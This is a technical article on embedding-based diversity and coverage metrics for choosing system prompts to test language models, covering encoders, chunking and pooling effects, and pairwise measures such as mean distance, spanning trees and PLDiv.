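# Embedding-based diversity and coverage metrics for language model test prompts

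## What it means for a set of test prompts to be spread out

Embedding-based diversity metrics measure how varied a collection of texts is, and coverage metrics measure how much of a wider collection it represents. To compute either, a tester converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how far apart the lists are. Researchers apply these metrics to training data, text generated by language models, and prompts used to test models for unsafe or unwanted behavior.

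Many of those test prompts are deployment instructions, which developers usually call system prompts. A deployment instruction is the standing text a company writes to set a model's role, tools and rules before any user writes to it. In one example from Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, an airline instructs the model in its customer service app not to discuss current weather, presumably so that customers do not take its remarks as authoritative advice on flight delays. Companies that build on Claude can also give it a persona, limit it to one line of work or expand what users may ask of it. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company keeps a fairly small set of rules that no developer can override and treats a larger set as adjustable defaults.

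The same model can therefore behave differently from one product to the next. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) held the user requests fixed for each of 13 models and varied only the deployment instruction. They wrote 72 instructions, covering eight kinds (such as those that prioritize answering directly, refusing, or asking for clarification) at three levels of explicitness, with three wordings each. All 13 models refused more readily under the refusal instructions than under the answering ones, although the evidence for the three proprietary models comes from only 28 to 30 requests each.

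A test under one instruction can thus miss what happens under another, and nobody can try them all, because deployment instructions are free text of any length. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) studied 407 of them from 62 vendors and found average lengths ranging from about 1,000 words for search assistants to about 7,000 for tools that build apps. The dataset behind *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) holds 57,500 unique prompts from public code on GitHub, and it excludes prompts in private code. A tester who can run only 50 instructions, or 500, has to judge whether the selection is varied enough. A person can compare ten by reading them, but hardly 500, so a score is appealing.

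### From texts to distances

An encoder, or embedding model, is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers called the text's embedding. MiniLM-L6-v2, a small encoder common in this research, produces 384 numbers whether the text is a greeting or a paragraph. The individual numbers have no readable meaning, but an embedding's position relative to others is informative because developers train encoders of this type to place sentences with similar meanings close together.

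The usual gauge of closeness is the angle between two embeddings. For embeddings *x* and *y*, the cosine distance is

$$d(x,y) = 1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths, and the whole fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. Two embeddings that point the same way have distance 0, two at right angles have distance 1, and two that point in opposite directions have distance 2. For example, the toy embeddings (4, 3) and (3, 4) have a dot product of 24 and each has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 and the distance is 0.04. Doubling every number in one of them would not change the distance, because it depends only on the vectors' directions.

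Embeddings can detect similarities that word matching misses. Patsakis and colleagues found that the instructions of two coding agents, Devin and Amp, had a cosine similarity of 0.915 (a distance of less than 0.09), although they shared only 1.4% of their five-word sequences. Across the pairs they examined, embedding similarity and word overlap were only weakly correlated (0.175).

The encoder determines which kind of similarity a distance measures. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan et al., 2026) compared essays by people with essays by language models on the same topics. With an encoder trained on meaning, the average distance between essays was 0.825 for the people and 0.824 for the models. With an encoder trained on style, the averages were 0.348 and 0.089. The models' essays were nearly as spread out in meaning as the people's, but much more alike in style. Neither encoder was trained on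 how a language model behaves when it receives the text as an instruction.

### Diversity and coverage

Diversity is how much the members of a set differ from one another, and a tester can compute it from the set alone. Coverage is how much of a stated space has a test prompt near it, so the tester must first define that space. For example, fifty instructions for customer service bots in fifty industries may lie far apart and earn a high diversity score, but they are a poor sample of everything companies do with the model because they include no coding agent. Conversely, if a bank plans only one kind of assistant, twenty rather similar instructions may cover everything it intends to deploy.

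The space that test prompts are spread over can be a written list. OpenAI has released a test suite that uses a small number of examples to try to cover as many assertions as possible from its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. This kind of coverage can be measured without an encoder, by counting the assertions that have at least one example.

There is no such list for deployment instructions, so testers use a reference set, a collection of instructions they assume is representative. *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024) includes a measure that finds the most similar item in the set under study for each item in the reference set, then adds up those similarities. However, published work uses the term "coverage" loosely. The same survey classes the number of different words in a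 dataset as a coverage measure, although that count needs nothing outside the dataset and so measures diversity under the distinction above.

A coverage score is also limited by the quality of its reference set. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) draws on 1,309 system prompts from vendors' published pages and popular GitHub collections, and describes them as indicative rather than exhaustive because many companies keep their prompts confidential. The collection that Patsakis and colleagues studied contains 155 chat assistants, 108 coding agents and 5 search assistants, and most of its files are leaks or reconstructions whose accuracy nobody can confirm. Even if test prompts cover such a collection well, it is unknown how closely the collection resembles what companies deploy.

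### Variety, balance and disparity

Even without a reference set, "spread out" can mean several things. In *A General Framework for Analyzing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, Stirling (2007) compared how fields from ecology to energy policy use the word "diversity" and found the same three properties underlying its use.

Variety is the number of kinds of prompt in a set. A set of twelve deployment instructions for bank helpers, school tutors and coding agents has a variety of three. Replacing a few of them with instructions for travel agents and recipe assistants raises it to five.

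Balance is how evenly a set's members are divided among the kinds. A set of four bank helpers, four tutors and four coding agents is better balanced than a set of ten bank helpers, one tutor and one coding agent.

Disparity is how much the kinds differ from each other. A set with a bank helper, a chess tutor and a coding agent is more disparate than one with a bank helper, a mortgage helper and an insurance helper, even though both have three kinds in equal numbers.

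Increasing any one of the three properties while the other two stay fixed increases diversity. But the other two seldom stay fixed, and counting kinds requires a judgment about disparity. In one of Stirling's examples, a community of twenty beetle species is less diverse than one with fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. Whether a bank helper and a mortgage helper count as one kind or two depends on which differences matter to the tester. Someone testing whether a model leaks customer records might sort instructions by the databases the model can reach and ignore the industry. Disparity also can't replace the other two properties. Stirling notes that an energy supply with 90% from one of three very different sources might reasonably count as less diverse than an equal mix of three sources that differ less.

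Most embedding-based metrics use the embeddings directly, without sorting prompts into labeled kinds. The tester avoids the awkward decision of which prompts count as the same kind, but the metric then depends on how the encoder represents similarity.

A metric that compares items only in pairs can miss differences between whole sets. In an example adapted from van Dam (2019), *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, three deployment instructions contain three rules each. If all three share one rule, the set holds seven different rules. If each pair shares a different rule, the set holds six. In both cases, any two instructions have one rule in common out of five, so every score based on pairwise overlap is the same. Van Dam's proposed alternative uses the features across the whole set and gives 2.08 for the first set and 1.89 for the second.

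Language researchers have been slow to say which property they mean by "diversity". *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 269 papers with "diverse" or "diversity" in the title. Only 188 of them quantified diversity, using about 80 measures under more than 100 names. Hardly any measured balance by itself.

### Where the measures come from

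Ecologists faced the same problem earlier. The simplest measure of diversity, the number of species, can mislead. Leinster (2020) points out in *Entropy and diversity* that there are eight species of great ape, but 99.99% of all great apes are human, so in effect there is one. Ecologists therefore use an effective number of species, which is the number of equally common species that would be as diverse as the actual community. After decades of competing indices, a growing consensus formed around a family of effective numbers called the Hill numbers. These treat any two species as completely different, which *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) identifies as an obstacle to using them beyond ecology. The Vendi score is an effective number that accounts for degrees of similarity.

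A second line of work began with researchers trying to detect repetition in machine-generated text. Distinct-n divides the number of different words or short word sequences by the total number, and Self-BLEU measures how much the word sequences in each text recur in the others. Both depend only on wording. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) collects 21 measures that use embeddings instead, some of them from chemistry and computer vision.

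The case for spreading out test prompts comes from software testing. In adaptive random testing, a tester generates candidate inputs at random and runs the one farthest from those already tried. In *Test Set Diameter*, Feldt, Poulding and colleagues (2015) extended the idea from pairs of inputs to whole sets, using a file compression program to measure difference. The less a set shrinks when its inputs are compressed together, the more they differ. Their method picked the longest inputs first, because a long text has more room to be different, so they ran a separate experiment with inputs of similar size to check that length did not fully explain the results.

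Spreading tests out makes sense if the inputs that make a program fail sit together in connected regions, because an input far from those that passed then has a better chance of landing in a region nobody has examined. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025) applied this reasoning to language models in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, varying the inputs to 46 prompt templates. Choosing distant inputs often exposed failures sooner than random choice, though the benefit depended heavily on the task and the distance measure. For deployment instructions, the corresponding assumption is that a model will tend to get the same result, pass or fail, under instructions whose embeddings are close.

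### Two kinds of error

An encoder embeds the text of an instruction, but the tester cares about how the model behaves when given that instruction. Instructions with similar embeddings can produce different behavior, and instructions with distant embeddings can produce similar behavior.

A metric can place two instructions far apart even when the model behaves alike under both. For example, one instruction might set up a supermarket's recipe assistant and another a school's physics tutor, each with a rule to decline any request that could enable physical harm. An encoder trained on meaning will tend to separate them because one is about food and the other about physics. If users ask how to make a toxic gas and the model refuses under both, adding the second instruction raises the diversity score, but the tester learns very little about harmful compliance. Someone testing the model's tone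 with schoolchildren might find the same pair quite informative, so whether the distance is an error depends on the behavior under test.

A metric can also place two instructions close together when the model behaves differently under them. One of Gupta and Tanwisuth's example rules is "if you are unsure whether a request is safe, refuse by default". Changing "refuse" to "answer" leaves eleven of the twelve words the same, so an encoder may well place the two versions close together. A model that follows its instructions will refuse a doubtful request under the first version and answer it under the second. A tester who removes near-duplicates before testing could discard either one.

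## Turning long deployment instructions into vectors

The example rules so far were each a sentence long, but real deployment instructions run to thousands of words, most of which concern tools and formatting. Before computing any metric, a tester must choose which part of each prompt to embed, how to fit it into the encoder, whether to remove names and shared text, and which encoder to use. These choices can change the distances between prompts far more than the rule under test does.

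### What the prompts contain

The 407 prompts that Patsakis and colleagues collected in June and July 2026 are examples of deployment instructions. Encoders measure length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The last two columns of the table are estimates based on four tokens for every three English words.

| Type of product | Files | Mean words | Standard deviation | 256-token chunks in an average prompt | Share that fits in 512 tokens |
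|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 155 | 5,630 | 7,114 | 29 | 7% |
| Coding agent | 108 | 3,878 | 4,975 | 20 | 10% |
| Narrow or embedded assistant | 99 | 1,368 | 2,218 | 7 | 28% |
| Autonomous agent | 22 | 4,590 | 6,906 | 24 | 8% |
| App builder | 18 | 7,153 | 12,219 | 37 | 5% |
| Search or research assistant | 5 | 989 | 345 | 5 | 39% |

Patsakis and colleagues split each prompt into paragraph-like blocks and classified the blocks by keyword. About 58% of the classified words concerned tools and protocols, 12% formatting and style, and only 5% safety policy. In prompts for coding and autonomous agents, tools and protocols took up more than 80%. Even rules with emphatic words such as NEVER or MUST NOT were mostly about operations. Of 4,725 such lines, 639 dealt with tool use and 56 with safety or harmful content.

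These shares are rough estimates. All but 31 of the files are leaks or reconstructions. The classifier assigned each mixed paragraph to a single category, and it matched the reference labels for 35 of the 48 blocks checked. Those labels also came from automated scoring, and no independent person checked them. Errors of this size probably don't explain a gap as wide as 58% to 5%, but the exact figures may be wrong.

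A prompt's apparent topic also depends on whether the text was published or leaked. Anthropic publishes some of its prompts, and Patsakis and colleagues matched five of them with leaked versions for the same models. The published texts averaged 3,080 words, with 34.5% on safety policy and 17.1% on tools. The leaked ones averaged 20,215 words, with 8.9% on safety and 57.2% on tools. A tester who mixes published and leaked prompts may therefore measure differences that come from how people obtained them.

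### Which text to embed

Embedding the whole prompt is the simplest choice, since it requires no judgment about what matters and anyone with the same files can repeat it. But the embedding mostly reflects what kind of product the prompt describes. Patsakis and colleagues compared 95 representative prompts and found that similarity between vendors largely tracked what the product does. Embedding similarity correlated only weakly with word overlap (0.175), which rules out copying as the main reason but does not show that the encoder captured the prompts' rules. If a prompt's nearest neighbors are all for the same kind of product but differ in the rule under test, whole-prompt embeddings are a poor fit for that test.

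A tester can instead extract the rules and embed only those, which removes most of the tool documentation. A person or model must then decide what counts as a rule, and mistakes in that decision affect the metric. Most of the extracted rules will still be about tools, so a tester interested in harmful requests also needs to select rules by subject. The main risk is missing a rule inside other material, such as a line in a tool's description that limits the tool to verified customers. The tester can check for this by reading a sample of the discarded text.

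The most detailed option is to give each rule its own embedding. A short rule then keeps its full weight however long the rest of the prompt is. But each prompt becomes a set of vectors, so the tester needs a way to compare sets, such as matching each rule to the closest rule in the other prompt. Pooling the rules from all the prompts is easier, but it measures how varied the rules are rather than how varied the prompts are, and one prompt with 200 rules then counts for more than twenty prompts with five rules each.

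Embedding each rule separately also loses the connections between rules. Patsakis and colleagues found that 286 files contain language calling for both brevity and thoroughness, and 85 contain language both for and against asking clarifying questions. These aren't necessarily contradictions, since one rule may apply only in certain cases, but separate embeddings don't record which rule prevails.

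For a test of one behavior, it makes sense to embed the rules about that behavior and compute a separate score from the whole prompts to measure how varied the products are.

### Prompts longer than the encoder's limit

Every encoder has a maximum input length. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) warns that the encoder discards any text beyond the limit without notice. With a limit of 512 tokens, the embedding would reflect only the first 7% of an average chat assistant's prompt. A tester can easily detect this by rewriting the last paragraph. If the embedding stays exactly the same, the encoder never processed that paragraph. Truncation is acceptable when the prompts are short or when the tester has moved the relevant rules to the front.

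The usual alternative is to split the prompt into chunks, embed each chunk and average the results, which is called mean pooling. Patsakis and colleagues did this with 256-token chunks. This method uses the whole prompt, but each part has very little effect on the final vector.

Take a prompt of 5,000 words, which makes about 26 chunks of 256 tokens. Suppose that every chunk's embedding is the same vector *u* of length 1, so their average is also *u*. Now replace one chunk with text whose embedding *v* is at right angles to *u*. The new average is (25*u* + *v*)/26, and its cosine distance from the old one is

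$$1 - \frac{25}{\sqrt{25^2 + 1^2}} \approx 0.0008$$

The prompt's embedding has barely moved, even though the replaced chunk may contain the rule that determines how the model behaves. In a prompt with six chunks, the same replacement would move the embedding by 0.019. For long prompts, doubling the number of chunks reduces the shift to about a quarter.

A realistic edit, such as changing "refuse" to "answer", has even less effect because it leaves most of the chunk unchanged. If the edit moves the chunk's own embedding by 0.1, the prompt's embedding moves by about 0.00014. Real chunks differ from one another, which makes the average somewhat easier to shift. But even if the 26 chunks' embeddings are 0.6 apart on average, replacing one chunk with text whose embedding is at right angles to the original's moves the prompt's embedding by at most about 0.0035.

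Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, proved a general version of this dilution. Let *k* be the number of parts, each with an embedding of length 1, and let *C*<sub>pair</sub> be the average cosine distance between two parts. The average distance between a part and the pooled embedding is then

$$C_{\text{mean}} = 1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{k-1}{k}\,C_{\text{pair}}}$$

The pooled embedding resembles individual chunks less when the chunks are more varied. If 26 chunks are 0.6 apart on average, a typical chunk is 0.35 away from the pooled embedding.

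Some encoders accept 8,192 tokens or more and can process most prompts in a single pass, but this does not prevent dilution. Gao and colleagues joined sentences in groups of ten, encoded each group in one pass, and found that the more the sentences differed, the farther the group's embedding was from theirs, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

A single pass can do worse than chunking. *Lost in a Single Vector* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both on searches for long documents in which only a short passage answers the query. For documents over 4,000 tokens in one synthetic task, an encoder built on the Dream 7B language model ranked the right document first 23% of the time with a single pass and 74% of the time with averaged chunks of 1,024 tokens. Chunking took three to four times as long.

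Chunk size mattered a great deal. Across all their tasks, the single pass averaged 63.4 points, compared with 61.2 for chunks of 128 tokens, 69.8 for 256 tokens, and 81.9 for 1,024 tokens. Very small chunks seem to lose the context that gives a passage its meaning. Taking the maximum at each vector position instead of the mean gave perfect results on one synthetic task but did badly on most of the realistic ones. Overlapping the chunks did not raise the average either.

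These results come from search, where a short query singles out one passage. A diversity metric compares whole prompts without singling out the important rule. Larger chunks may still give better embeddings, but a single rule takes up a smaller share of each chunk, so some of the dilution happens within the chunk instead.

Late chunking, also called contextualized chunking, is a compromise. The encoder processes as much text as fits, and the tester then averages the token vectors within each chunk, so that each chunk's embedding reflects the text around it. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) splits documents longer than the limit into as few windows as possible. An average leaked Claude prompt from the matched pairs would need about four windows of 8,192 tokens. Lyu and colleagues adapted the method to produce one embedding per document, and their version scored 81.5, almost the same as ordinary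 chunking.

### Position and length effects

Long-context encoders also give too much weight to the beginning of a text. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports that with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, a full text's embedding had a similarity of 0.87 to its beginning, 0.75 to its middle and 0.73 to its end. This could be because many texts open with a summary. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues, 2026) separated position from content by joining Wikipedia articles in every possible order. With the encoder jina-v3, English documents made of three articles had a similarity of 0.79 to the first article, 0.51 to the second and 0.46 to the third. With mGTE, the drop was much smaller in English (0.75 to 0.64) but very large in German (0.94 to 0.43).

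Deployment instructions often open by naming the assistant and its job, so this bias increases the weight of the persona and product in the embedding. A tester can check for it by shuffling the sections of a prompt and embedding each version. If two different prompts are no farther apart than two orderings of the same prompt, the distance between them means little. Encoding chunks separately and averaging their vectors mostly avoids the problem, since every chunk gets the same weight regardless of its position. Schuhmacher and colleagues also reduced the bias in mGTE by spreading the encoder's attention evenly over the text, but they tested this fix mainly on that encoder.

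Length also affects the diversity score of a whole set. Gao and colleagues proved that averaging each embedding in a set with others drawn at random from that set shrinks the average distance between embeddings, and that averaging more of them shrinks it further. In their test on sentences from scientific abstracts, joining each sentence to nine random ones reduced the average distance about three times as much as repeating it ten times, so mixing subjects matters more than length itself.

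A long deployment instruction is this kind of mixture, combining tool documentation, formatting rules and policy. A set of long prompts may therefore score as less diverse than a set of short ones even if its rules differ more. Feldt and colleagues found the reverse with file compression, where long inputs looked more different. A tester comparing two sets should match their prompt lengths as closely as possible. In one comparison, Su and colleagues used only texts of 201 to 300 characters so that long texts would not distort the scores.

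### Names and boilerplate

Changing only the names in a text can change its embedding substantially. In *What is in a name?*, Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025) made 20 versions of each of a set of film and book summaries by swapping the names of people and countries, then compared the versions using 14 encoders. The similarities should have been close to 1 because the plots were identical, but they averaged between 0.68 and 0.89, depending on the encoder. With MiniLM-L6-v2, changing the names produced a distance of about 0.30.

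They also wrote a two-sentence story in which Alejandro feeds an injured bird. Thirteen of the 14 encoders placed it closer to a story in which Alejandro eats the bird than to a reworded version in which Jelani feeds it. This example is weaker evidence because the two Alejandro stories share other words besides his name.

In a deployment instruction, the company or product name may appear in nearly every chunk. Averaging then preserves the name's effect but dilutes a rule that appears only once. Version numbers, dates and web addresses can recur in the same way. In one prompt of 34,900 words, Patsakis and colleagues counted 753 mentions of only 15 different model identifiers.

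Manchanda and Shivaswamy address this by deleting the names before embedding. They used language models for this step because the models were more accurate than standard name-recognition software in early trials. A tester can check whether this step is necessary by filling one template with fifty different company names and computing the diversity score. If the score is well above that of fifty identical copies, the names are inflating it.

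Some names affect behavior, however. Instructions to follow German law and Texas law may call for different answers, and masking the names would make the instructions look alike. It is safer to mask only names that should not affect the behavior under test, and to publish the list of masked names.

Long passages shared between prompts, or boilerplate, make their embeddings more similar and can hide the remaining differences. For example, about 54% of the five-word sequences in the coding agent RooCode's prompt also appear in the prompt of Cline, the open-source project it was based on. Removing shared passages before embedding makes the differences more visible. The tester should still leave these passages in the prompt given to the model, because they may govern its behavior. Exact and near copies of whole files need separate treatment. The 407 files include 29 clusters of near-duplicates,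 and counting each cluster once leaves 370 documents.

### The encoder determines what counts as different

Su and colleagues' *emb-diversity* is a Python tool that computes 22 diversity measures from any set of vectors. The user can name an encoder or choose one of two built-in options, meaning and style, each with a default encoder. The tool can also split long texts into chunks and pool the chunks' vectors.

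In a comparison of 826 essays by people and 826 by language models, the Vendi scores depended on the encoder, as did the average distances.

| Encoder | Vendi score, people's essays | Vendi score, models' essays |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning (all-mpnet-base-v2) | 89.0 | 83.8 |
| Style (Style-Embedding) | 3.3 | 1.57 |

The people's essays were about 6% more diverse when measured by meaning and about twice as diverse when measured by style. The size of the difference depends on the encoder, so a claim that one set is more diverse than another is incomplete unless it names the encoder.

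Scores from different encoders are also on different scales, so the gap between 89.0 and 3.3 does not mean that people vary their subject matter more than their style. Typical distances can differ even between encoders with the same purpose. When Gao and colleagues embedded the same sentences with three general-purpose encoders, the average distance was about 0.2 with e5-large, 0.6 with bge-large and 0.8 with all-mpnet, although the three perform about equally well in practical tasks. A rule such as "treat prompts closer than 0.3 as duplicates" therefore cannot be reused with a different encoder. The choice of encoder can even change how diversity measures rank against each other.

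An encoder trained on meaning responds strongly to subject matter. When Su and colleagues replaced some of 1,000 lines of news text with an equal number from scientific abstracts, GitHub and YouTube, the Vendi score rose from 90.1 to 202.7. This increase is appropriate for someone assembling varied training data, but not for someone testing whether a model obeys a refusal rule.

*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) reports that the style encoder's developers trained it on Reddit posts to recognize which ones had the same author. They used the conversation or forum a post came from as a stand-in for its topic, so that the encoder would depend less on subject matter. The encoder could help a tester check that a set includes differently written prompts, but Reddit posts are very different from deployment instructions full of headings and tool definitions.

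### Encoders that can focus on one aspect

Some encoders accept a short request along with the text, such as to represent a customer's emotion. Developers call this request an instruction, but it goes to the encoder and is unrelated to the deployment instruction. *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025) describes two designs. InstructOR joins the request to the text, and its developers trained it on many such pairs. InBedder treats the request as a question and builds the embedding from its answers. With either design, a tester who changes the request has to embed every prompt again.

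A tester could ask an encoder for "the rule about refusing requests" so that the vector leaves out the industry and the tools. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (Luo and Chatziafratis, 2026) tested whether encoders follow such requests. One test compared a customer's message with one with the same emotion and one with the same purpose, and checked whether the request determined which was closer. An encoder scores 100 if the request has no effect and 200 if it always follows the request. Encoders used without requests scored 100, while Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, whose developers trained it with requests, scored 190. On a harder test, in which each pair of sentences came with its own request, Qwen3-Embedding's distances had essentially no relation to the correct answers.

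Luo and Chatziafratis also found that ordinary embeddings can contain information that their distances do not reflect. A simple classifier could identify the country a news article was about from its embedding with 94% to 96% accuracy, but the articles did not group by country. To make the distances reflect the relevant aspect, they gave a language model each text with the question and used its attention to weight each word in the embedding. This made grouping by location 15 to 27 points better without retraining the encoder.

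The method only reweights what the encoder has already computed. For four of the five encoders tested, the gain was two to six times larger when the article named the country than when it implied it. A rule the prompt states outright would probably benefit more than one the reader has to infer. The experiments cut every text to 400 tokens, which is far shorter than a typical deployment instruction.

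In *Your Prompt Should Do More*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) tried about 50 requests on eight encoders and found that irrelevant requests often worked as well as relevant ones. On one set of science questions, a string of random keystrokes was among the best requests for one of the strongest encoders.

They then made the task harder by adding a paraphrase of each question to the pool of possible answers. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, instructed to find the answer, had ranked the right passage first 72.4% of the time. With the paraphrases present, this fell to 1.4%, because the model usually ranked the paraphrase first. Adding unrelated questions instead lowered it only to 68.5%. Further training with paraphrases as wrong answers raised the 1.4% to 47.0%. Some encoders were less affected, and two of the eight kept almost all of their accuracy in a translation task.

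The same encoder did very well in one study and very badly in the other. A likely reason is that emotion and purpose are properties of a single message, while finding an answer means matching a question to a different kind of text. A diversity metric is closer to the first case, because every prompt gets the same request. But Myntti and colleagues did not test grouping, and neither study used deployment instructions.

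The wording of the request can also matter. In *One Word Is Not Enough*, Ranjan (2025) added short phrases such as "meaning:" before single words and found that the best phrase varied by encoder. The effect is probably smaller on long prompts, but a tester should still try a few wordings and report the one used.

Luo and Chatziafratis's emotion test is easy to adapt. A tester can compare a recipe assistant that refuses doubtful requests with a recipe assistant that answers them and a physics tutor that refuses them. If the embedding request is about refusals, the first assistant should be closer to the tutor than to the other recipe assistant. An encoder that responds weakly to negation may still place the two recipe assistants together, in which case the embedding request has not removed the influence of topic.

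## Measures built from distances between pairs of prompts

Once every prompt has an embedding, a tester can compute the distance between each pair. A set of 500 prompts has 124,750 pairs, so a measure must reduce many distances to one number. Which of two sets counts as more diverse can depend on the measure.

The disagreements are easy to see with two small sets. Set A has five copies of a bank helper's deployment instructions and five copies of a coding agent's, and the two texts are 0.8 apart. Set B has ten different deployment instructions, each 0.4 from every other. Most testers would want set B, because set A is the same two tests repeated five times each.

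| Measure | Set A | Set B | Set B plus a copy of one prompt | Set B plus an outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.444 | 0.400 | 0.393 | 0.509 |
| Smallest pairwise distance | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Mean nearest-neighbor distance | 0 | 0.4 | 0.327 | 0.455 |
| Spanning-tree length | 0.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| PLDiv | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Graph entropy | 16.1 | 22.0 | 25.1 | 24.7 |

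The outlier in the last column is an eleventh prompt at distance 1 from all the others. Only mean pairwise distance ranks set A above set B.

### Mean pairwise distance

For *n* prompts, with *d<sub>ij</sub>* the distance between prompts *i* and *j*, the mean pairwise distance is

$$\bar{d} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d_{ij}$$

Su and colleagues describe mean pairwise distance as the most commonly used embedding-based measure. In set A, 25 of the 45 pairs match a bank helper with a coding agent, at distance 0.8, and the other 20 pairs are identical prompts, at distance 0. The mean is (25 × 0.8)/45, or 0.444, which is higher than set B's 0.4.

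The algebra of cosine distance explains this result. If every embedding has length 1 and *m* is their average, then

$$\bar{d} = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(1 - \|m\|^2\right)$$

The score therefore depends only on the number of prompts and the length of the average embedding. The squared length is 0.60 for set A and 0.64 for set B. Two groups of prompts whose embeddings point in very different directions give a short average, whether each group contains five distinct prompts or five copies of one prompt.

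The mean distance is also highest when the prompts are at the extremes. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, compared two arrangements of 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. Stacking four points on each corner gave a mean of 0.91, the highest possible, while spreading the points over the square gave 0.71. A tester who picks prompts to maximize the mean may end up with a few extreme prompts and many near-copies of them.

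Adding a copy of a prompt usually lowers the mean distance, as it does for set B, but copying an unusual prompt can raise it. Suppose nine prompts are 0.1 apart and a tenth prompt is 0.8 from each of them. The mean is 0.24, and adding a second copy of the tenth prompt raises it to 0.33.

### Distances to the nearest neighbor

The smallest pairwise distance is the minimum of *d<sub>ij</sub>* over all pairs. It is high only if no two prompts are close, so one copied prompt lowers set B's score from 0.4 to 0. The measure is therefore a poor way to compare collections that contain repeats. In the collection of 407 real prompts, near-duplicates would keep the smallest distance close to zero no matter how varied the other prompts were.

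The smallest distance between any two prompts works better as a rule for choosing prompts than as a measure for comparing existing sets. Mironov and Prokhorenkova note that maximizing it pushes the closest items apart and so spreads a set evenly, even though it is unreliable for comparisons. Adaptive random testing uses the same idea when it runs the candidate farthest from those already tried.

The mean nearest-neighbor distance, or Chamfer distance, uses every prompt instead of only the closest pair:

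$$\text{Chamfer} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j \neq i} d_{ij}$$

The score is high when each prompt is far from its closest neighbor. A copied prompt lowers set B's score to 0.327 because the copy and its original are at distance 0 from each other, while the other nine prompts' distances to their closest neighbors stay the same.

This measure detects local crowding but not the number of separate groups. A set of five different prompts, each included twice, scores 0, the same as a set of ten copies of one prompt. In another of Mironov and Prokhorenkova's examples, a set of 15 identical points and one different point scores higher than a set of eight distinct points that each appear twice.

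### The minimum spanning tree

A spanning tree links all the prompts together without loops, and the minimum spanning tree does so with the smallest total length. To build it, the tester goes through the pairs from closest to farthest and adds a link whenever it joins two prompts that are not yet connected, even indirectly. The finished tree *T* has *n* − 1 links, and its length is

$$L = \sum_{(i,j) \in T} d_{ij}$$

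Set A's tree has eight links of length 0 and one of length 0.8, for a total of 0.8. Set B's has nine links of length 0.4, for a total of 3.6. The total length is high when there are many prompts and each is far from the rest of the set. An exact copy joins the tree through a link of length 0, so adding one doesn't change the total.

Near-copies do add length. If a tester adds a hundred lightly edited versions of one prompt and each needs a link of 0.02, the tree grows by 2.0, more than half of set B's total. The length also grows with the number of prompts, so it isn't a fair way to compare sets of different sizes. Dividing by *n* − 1 gives the average link, which depends less on size, but exact copies then lower the score. Adding one exact copy to set B lowers its average from 0.40 to 0.36.

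### PLDiv

*PLDiv* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) proposes a measure that squares the lengths of the links. The measure comes from topological data analysis, which studies the shape of a set of points by tracking how they connect at different scales.

The calculation starts with every prompt in its own group. A distance threshold then rises from zero, and two groups merge when the threshold reaches the shortest distance between them. These merging distances are the lengths of the spanning tree's links. For each merge at distance *ℓ*, the method draws a triangle with base *ℓ* and height *ℓ*/2, whose area is *ℓ*²/4. PLDiv is the total area:

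$$\text{PLDiv} = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{(i,j) \in T} d_{ij}^2$$

The score is 0.8²/4 = 0.16 for set A and 9 × 0.4²/4 = 0.36 for set B. Adding an exact copy of a prompt doesn't change the score, because the copy merges with its original at distance 0 and its triangle has no area.

Squaring the link lengths means that short links add very little. The hundred lightly edited prompts that added 2.0 to the tree's length would add only 0.01 to PLDiv. Long links count for more: one link of 0.8 contributes as much as four links of 0.4, so set A's two distinct prompts score the same as five distinct prompts that are 0.4 apart.

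These figures use cosine distance. Ba and colleagues also used straight-line (Euclidean) distance, which changes what PLDiv measures. For embeddings of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, and both distances produce the same tree. PLDiv computed from straight-line distances is then half the tree's length in cosine distance, or 0.4 for set A and 1.8 for set B. Reporting this PLDiv alongside the tree's length therefore adds no information.

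Ba and colleagues compared PLDiv with the Vendi score and two other measures, using five encoders, on sets of ten short texts that people had rated for diversity. The texts were story endings, dialogue replies, or completions of a three-word prompt. PLDiv matched the ratings well for dialogue and prompt completions, but other measures did better on stories. *Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective* (Ba, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the work, described PLDiv as comparable to the Vendi score on stories and prompt completions and better on dialogue.

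Repeated texts may explain the weaker result. Exact copies appeared in 118 of the 203 story sets, compared with 53 dialogue sets and 35 prompt sets. The story ratings also correlated at 0.82 with the number of distinct texts in the set. When Ba and colleagues kept only the 85 story sets without copies, PLDiv had the highest correlation with the ratings under every encoder, ranging from 0.55 to 0.63, compared with 0.54 to 0.59 for the Vendi score.

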